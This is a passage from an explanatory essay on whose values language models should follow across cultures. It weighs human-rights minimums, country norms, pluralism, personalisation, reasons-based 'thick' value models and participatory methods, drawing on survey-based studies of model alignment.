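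Most of the trained models settled on nearly one answer per question, but it often wasn't the best single guess. When asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 54% of the human respondents chose "somewhat", while nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a cautious choice that stays close to most people's views. But "somewhat" would have been closer on average, because an option that more than half of people choose is always the median. Across all questions, the trained models gave the most common human answer only about half the time.

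This failure differs from the exaggerated group differences in the profile study. A model that gives Nigerians and New Zealanders the same answer is largely ignoring where people are from, not applying a stereotype of Nigeria. That has made it slightly more accurate on average, but it can become less accurate for particular groups. For the Nigerian group that the models had matched worst, training on all 14 countries lowered Qwen2.5 7B's alignment from 51.5 to 37.6 and Llama-3.1 8B's from 50.4 to 42.5, while three other models improved. When the training data left out Americans and Australians, all six models got worse for this group.

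Sampling many answers from the trained models, instead of always taking the most likely one, would help show how much variety has been lost. If the samples matched the spread of opinion within each country, developers could recover that variety by changing how the models choose their answers. Otherwise, they would have to change the training.

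## Whose concept of a value should a model use?

Every method of adapting a model needs a target, and choosing one isn't only a technical decision. Developers usually start with a written description of the values they want. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, around five values: harm minimization, care, honesty and transparency, human agency, and faithfulness to what people intend. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so that they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. In those situations, a model has to rely on its own concept of harm or care.

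### Words that nobody objects to

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) argues that phrases such as "aligned with human values" are what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called empty signifiers. An empty signifier has no fixed meaning, so groups that want different things can all support it. Whichever group defines it can then present its own meaning as everyone's.

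A value can't stay vague once training starts, because training needs data. Someone must decide which qualities the data will measure and whose definition of each quality to use. In what Kirk and colleagues call a prescriptive approach, the developer writes detailed guidelines and treats disagreement between raters as error. In a descriptive approach, raters use their own understanding of the word, and the developer treats their disagreement as information. Even a prescriptive approach doesn't completely fix the meaning. In one project that Kirk and colleagues describe, raters had precise definitions of qualities such as safety, but agreement between them was still poor.

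The charge of emptiness fits some of the Model Spec's words better than others. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Firm boundaries have content, but foreseeing consequences doesn't settle which are worse. If the shopkeeper asks whether he should leave the shop, a model could foresee that he would have more leisure and his parents less support, and still not know whether leaving or staying would do more harm. Care includes following relevant social norms, which could be those of his town or those of therapists in California. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. This definition has content, and some people would dispute how much agency should matter compared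 with duty.

Examples could supply what the definitions leave out. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If so, the examples mostly cover cases on which different concepts of harm already agree. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) states that AI should be "fair, safe, and freely available", which people can agree with whether they think fairness means equal shares or rewards for effort.

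A good reason to use vague words is that a precise definition would impose one group's meaning on everybody. The new Spec also tells models to consider context carefully, and to use conversations and memories to work out what people want. But the vaguer the word, the more the model relies on a concept that it absorbed from text and that nobody wrote down.

### A minimum of human rights

One answer is to hold every model to a minimum such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whatever the user's culture. The best argument for this is that some people need protection from the majority around them. In the World Values Survey, 91% of people in New Zealand but only 23% in Tajikistan said a man is never justified in beating his wife. A model that copied local opinion could give a beaten woman in Tajikistan worse advice than one in New Zealand, even if she was among the 23%.

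Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, tested whether models with less Western values give more answers that violate human rights. Five older models answered WVS questions. Three language models then judged whether each answer violated any article of the UN declaration or of three regional charters, and the majority judgment counted. The table shows the share of answers that violated at least one article. GPT-3.5 gave the answers most similar to those of people in WEIRD countries, and BLOOM, which was trained on text in 46 languages, gave the least similar.

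| Charter | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-3 | Qwen | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | 13.9% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 14.0% | 15.6% |
| South-East Asian | 16.7% | 13.5% | 15.8% | 13.7% | 14.2% |
| Arab | 13.0% | 10.8% | 16.4% | 15.4% | 12.3% |
| African | 15.3% | 13.1% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 15.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the less WEIRD models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. That figure comes from comparing them with GPT-4 under the UN declaration. They were only 0.1 to 1.7 points worse than GPT-3.5, the most WEIRD model, and both did better than GPT-3.5 under the South-East Asian charter. GPT-3.5 also gave three of the paper's seven example violations, including agreement that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is.

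The way answers were judged adds more doubt. The judges matched human decisions on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, but if about 14% of answers are violations, a judge that never flagged one would be right 86% of the time. Some answers were also wrongly counted as violations. The judges flagged GPT-4 and BLOOM for answering that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections, which describes what happens without endorsing it. So the study gives little reason to think that a less Western model must respect rights less.

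It does show that a minimum standard has to distinguish what a model reports from what it recommends. A health worker in Tajikistan needs to know what people there think about domestic violence. A model can report the 23% figure accurately and still tell every user that beating one's wife is wrong.

The objection that this minimum is Western is weaker now than in 1948, when the UN adopted the declaration and most of today's African countries were still colonies. African, Arab and South-East Asian governments have since adopted their own charters, which also commit them to dignity and equality, although the African charter gives more weight to collective rights and the other two to sovereignty and local values. Governments don't always speak for their people, but so many have made this commitment that it is hard to dismiss as Western.

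The complaint that rights settle too few questions is harder to answer. Both replies to the shopkeeper respect his rights. Even where rights apply, people have to interpret them. Two of the researchers classified the same sample by hand and disagreed about 12% of it, mostly over gender equality and discrimination. One dispute was whether not wanting drug addicts as neighbours violates anyone's rights or is just a preference. A minimum of rights is worth having, but the model also needs something else to guide it where rights don't settle the question.

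### Each country's values

The next answer is to give people advice that fits the culture they live in. Even someone who rejects the local norms has to live with neighbours who hold them. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) points out that individual preferences can't determine how to behave in situations that depend on relationships and shared expectations. For example, a guest who prefers to be blunt still benefits from knowing that his hosts will find it insulting.

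This is more useful if a person's country reveals a lot about them. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) compared ten recent models with 50,116 people in 30 countries, nearly all European, who answered the European Social Survey. The researchers scored how close each person's answers were to each model's, then measured how well they could predict the scores from the person's country, from 15 social factors such as education, income and religion, or from both.

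Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in the scores, depending on the model, which was at least as much as all 15 social factors together. The models were closest to people in Sweden and furthest from people in Bulgaria, and the difference between these two countries was bigger than that between any two groups defined by a single social factor. The gaps between countries barely shrank when the researchers reweighted the countries' samples to have the same social make-up, so Bulgarians don't differ from the models simply because fewer of them are rich or have degrees.

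Country explained much less for most of the models on 21 questions about basic values, such as how much a person cares about tradition or independence. Wightman and colleagues suggest that the wider set of questions, which covers topics such as climate change and gay rights, partly captures a country's political climate and media. If a developer used such a survey to teach a model a country's values, much of what the model learned could be the politics of the year when people took the survey.

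Country and social factors together explained between 28% and 43% of the variation, leaving at least 57% unexplained even for the best-predicted model. Some of the unexplained variation is noise in people's answers. The figures also describe how well models fit people, not how much people's values depend on their country. Still, a model given someone's location and 15 other facts about them would often be wrong about what they value.

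The main danger of fitting a model to a country is that it imposes the majority's norms on dissenters. Yao and colleagues surveyed more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. On their measure, values differed by an average of 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture and 0.354 between cultures. Including a more distant country would probably have raised the second figure. If the shopkeeper's daughter asks whether she has to take over the shop one day, a model fitted to the town would favor her father's view before she had explained her own.

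A culture's norm is not obvious either. Yao and colleagues asked participants what they valued and what they thought their community expected, and the answers differed. When language models played members of these communities, the models' answers were nearly always closer to the perceived expectations than to the personal values. A model could therefore enforce a norm that most people in a town follow only because they believe everyone else supports it.

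Defenders of this answer can treat the local norm as a default. The model would use it when it has no other information about the user, describe it as what people there usually expect, and drop it if the user objects. This is a sensible use of cultural information, but it works only if dissenters feel able to object. It also gives the culture much less authority than the original proposal.

### A range of views

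A model could also avoid choosing one culture's view. In 2024, Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three ways for a model to be pluralistic. Suppose a user's sister gave up ten years to nurse their mother, who has now died, and the user asks whether it would be fair to divide the inheritance equally.

| Form | What the model does | Its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Gives all the reasonable views in one reply | An equal split treats you alike, a larger share for your sister recognises her work, and some families would look at who needs the money |
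| Steerable | Takes up a particular view when asked to | For a user who believes that rewards should follow effort: your sister should get more |
| Distributional | Gives each view as often as a population holds it | If 60% of people favour an equal split and 40% a larger share for the sister, it recommends the first in 60% of replies and the second in 40% |

Distributional pluralism can be written as a condition on the model's probabilities:

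$$P_{\text{model}}(a \mid q) \approx P_{\text{population}}(a \mid q)$$

for every answer $a$ to a question $q$. It is useful for simulating a survey, but strange for giving advice. If the users who ask are divided 60 to 40 as well, such replies match a user's own view less often than always recommending the equal split would. More importantly, two sisters who asked separately might get opposite answers for no reason.

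Steerable pluralism respects the user's view if the user knows what it is and states it. When the model has to infer the view from the user's nationality or profile, this approach has the same problems with stereotypes as other kinds of adaptation.

The Overton form is the most attractive for advice, because it lets people recognise their own view and shows them others. But someone has to decide which views are reasonable. A model with a narrow concept of fairness might leave out the view that sons should inherit everything, while one that includes every view some society accepts would include it. Human rights could serve as the standard, so the first answer may be a necessary part of this one. Yao and colleagues add that datasets of reasonable views often contain little evidence about which communities hold them. A list that looks varied could therefore contain views from only one community.

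An agent can't always give a range. If the sisters ask it to transfer the money, it has to send each of them a specific amount. It could ask them first, but asking isn't practical for a system that makes thousands of small decisions a day.

### The person instead of the group

If a person's country and social position leave so much unexplained, the model could learn from the person directly. Most current training instead averages over the people who rate the model's answers. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to identify the preferences in such ratings. In one dataset, whose raters had to start conversations about values, a response that emphasised sustainability was 34 percentage points less likely to be preferred. A model trained on the average would learn to emphasise sustainability less with everyone, including the raters who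 cared about it.

Movva and colleagues then gave each rater their own weights, which they learned from a few examples. The idea can be written as

$$\Pr(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\Big(\alpha + \sum_j (\beta_j + \delta_{uj})\, z_j\Big)$$

Here, $z_j$ is how much more of feature $j$ response A has than response B, $\beta_j$ is the average rater's weight on that feature, and $\delta_{uj}$ is how far person $u$ departs from the average. The function $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability. The personal weights improved predictions of choices that were not used to fit them. A developer can also set $\delta_{uj}$ to zero for some features, such as political ones, so that a user who prefers paragraphs to bullet points gets them without getting only the politics they already agree with.

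If the developer applies this safeguard by allowing personal weights only on style, the model learns nothing about the user's values. Allowing them on values too may create the echo chamber that the safeguard was supposed to prevent. The developer therefore has to choose which values can be personalised, based on its own view of which are safe.

People's choices between responses may also contain little information about their values. Yao and colleagues looked at the reasons people gave for their choices in PRISM, a dataset of conversations that were meant to involve values or controversy. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the response's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% mentioned accuracy. Even when the two responses differed most in the values they expressed, only 10.4% of comments mentioned agreement with values. The dataset may be part of the reason.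 Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question, so raters seldom had a clear choice between values.

*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026), a review that draws on the economist Amartya Sen, notes that people's preferences adapt to what is possible for them. Better data wouldn't solve this deeper problem. The shopkeeper may have stopped wanting holidays because he could never take one, and a model that learned from his choices would conclude that he doesn't value leisure. But the model shouldn't assume that he secretly does, since plenty of people are content without holidays. His choices look the same either way, so the model would have to ask him why he made them.

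### Values with their reasons

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan et al., 2025) proposes that AI systems should store the reasons behind people's values. It criticises two common ways of recording values. A ranking of preferences shows that someone puts family above career, but not whether this comes from love or from pressure. A principle in plain text, such as "be helpful", has no structure that determines how to apply it. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, a model could decide that the most helpful response is to give them, to refuse, or to explain the ideas.

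Their alternative is a thick model of value, named after thick concepts such as cruelty. It is a structured record that takes a position on what can count as a value while leaving open which values anyone should hold. Edelman and colleagues describe four ways to impose the structure:

- Limit what a value can be about, for example by excluding things that people want only as a means to something else.
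- Require a link to a real practice or situation in which people treat the value as a reason.
- Test whether the value stays useful from many people's points of view.
- Accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, for instance by correcting something the old one overlooked.

For the shopkeeper, a thick record might be that he keeps the shop open because his father can no longer work and the neighbours depend on it. If a cousin offered to take over, a model could infer from this record that the shopkeeper's reasons for staying had changed, which it could not infer from "family above leisure" alone.

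Yao and colleagues' data support the idea that people with different values can give the same answer. A participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation. The participant in Singapore was concerned that information should be accurate, while the one in China was concerned that misinformation threatened public order. They would probably disagree about a true report that caused a panic.

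The record probably also needs to include context. Participants' answers to a standard values questionnaire predicted which of two values they would put first in a concrete situation only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They gave more weight to conformity than to independence in questions about law and justice, but far more to independence in questions about their own life choices.

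Knowing how someone ranks their values may still not narrow down their answers much. When participants ranked the values behind their own answers, a language model judged 95.3% of the answers consistent with the rankings. After the researchers swapped the top two values, the model still judged 84.5% consistent. Most answers therefore fit either order, which is a problem for a system that must infer an answer from a ranking.

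Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working systems. A more serious worry is that the structure could carry one culture's assumptions unnoticed. They describe an experiment by Klingefjord and colleagues in which people discussed how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted it to tell her not to have one, because of the Bible. After an interview with a language model, they had instead described the chance to consult trusted mentors, or a way to connect the choice to her own relationship with faith and conscience. Edelman and colleagues see this as progress from a slogan to the underlying value. But for some believers obedience to scripture is the value, and the interview may have translated it into terms a secular listener finds easier to accept.

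The reply is that a thick model works like a grammar, which limits how people can express themselves without choosing what they express. One could test whether this is true of a particular format by giving the finished records back to devout participants and asking whether anything important is missing, preferably with an interviewer from their own community.

### Letting the people affected decide

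The last answer is that the people affected by a model's concept of fairness should help decide what it is. Developers can't assume they already know what people want. Li describes work in which historically disadvantaged groups in the United States proposed rules for AI that differed from the developers' rules.

Moral Graph Elicitation, a method developed by Klingefjord and colleagues, is one way to do this. After the interviews, participants compare two values in a particular situation and judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one to the other. These judgments form a network, which an algorithm uses to look for the values that people regard as wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value wasn't chosen. That is encouraging, but Americans share institutions and a language, and the method hasn't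 been tested on a dispute between people in Denmark and Iraq.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs*, tried to negotiate such disputes automatically. They trained eight models on WVS answers from eight countries, including Denmark, Iraq, the United States and Thailand, and had them bargain in pairs over guidelines. In each round, a model proposed the guideline with the highest value of

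$$U = 5 \times \text{consistency} + 5 \times \text{acceptance} + 2 \times \text{novelty}$$

Consistency measures how similar the guideline is to the model's starting position, acceptance measures how similar it is to the other side's current guidelines, and novelty measures how much it differs from the model's own earlier proposals. Bargaining ended when neither side could gain from a new proposal. In ordinary debates between the American and Thai models, the outcome moved towards the American side, while the negotiated outcomes were more balanced.

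However, the first two terms are cosine similarities between pieces of text. Suppose the two starting positions are at right angles, and ignore novelty. A model that repeats its own position scores $5 \times 1 + 5 \times 0 = 5$. A statement halfway between the two has a cosine of 0.71 with each, and scores $5 \times 0.71 + 5 \times 0.71 = 7.1$. Such a statement, perhaps "Respect both family duty and personal choice", would win the negotiation without settling what the shopkeeper should do, so the procedure could reward the kind of phrase that Kirk and colleagues complain about. No Thai or Iraqi person took part in the negotiation, and the survey respondents whose answers trained the models never agreed to a compromise.

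Li warns that real participation puts the work of explaining values on communities, and that its quality depends on whether they have the social infrastructure to organise it. Groups with more free time and better organisations could end up with models that suit them better. Paying participants and recruiting across age, region and ethnicity would reduce this problem, though a developer would still choose which groups to invite.

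Public input can also produce principles too vague to be useful. Edelman and colleagues cite a public consultation that produced the principle that the AI "should be fun". A better procedure would ask people to decide specific cases as well as agree on wording, particularly cases where two accepted values conflict. If participants from Nairobi and Leeds agree on the word "fair" but divide the same inheritance differently, the procedure at least records their disagreement, and a developer can see that they mean different things by the word.

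### What each answer needs from the model

These answers can be combined, and the right combination depends on who bears the consequences. The shopkeeper's own reasons should count most in deciding whether he takes a holiday. His parents should have a say when a system plans the family's week, and the public should have a say when a system divides a welfare budget. Rights set limits in all three cases. Whether a combination would work also depends on what the model has learned.

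| Answer | Bundle | Shared core | Culture-indexed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights as a minimum | The model reads "dignity" in one culture's sense, so developers must spell out cases | The core could support the minimum, if it covers the same cases | The minimum must hold whichever culture the context selects |
| Each country's values | The model has no other concept to switch to and needs new training | Only the local additions have to change | The model needs accurate versions and a reliable way to select one |
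| A range of views | Foreign views come out as variations on one culture's view, or as caricatures | The views differ outside the core | The model can draw on several versions at once |
| The individual | The model must unlearn one culture's weights for each user who doesn't share them | The model has to learn only what the core leaves open | The user's own words must override the cues of nationality |
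| Values with reasons | The model may misread reasons that are unfamiliar in the default culture | Reasons can connect a local duty to a concern that everyone shares | Reasons and context help to select the right version |
| People affected decide | Agreed wording isn't enough, because the model fills it with one culture's examples | Agreed wording is enough for clear cases | The wording must also fix whose version of each word applies |

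Written principles are least reliable under the bundle hypothesis, because the model would interpret any improved wording with the same narrow concept. Decided cases are useful under all three hypotheses: developers can use them to train a model that has a bundle, to find where a shared core ends, and to detect when a culture-indexed model has selected the wrong version. A developer who doesn't know which hypothesis is true therefore has good reason to spend less effort on the list of values and more on collecting difficult cases, along with the judgments and reasons of the people affected.
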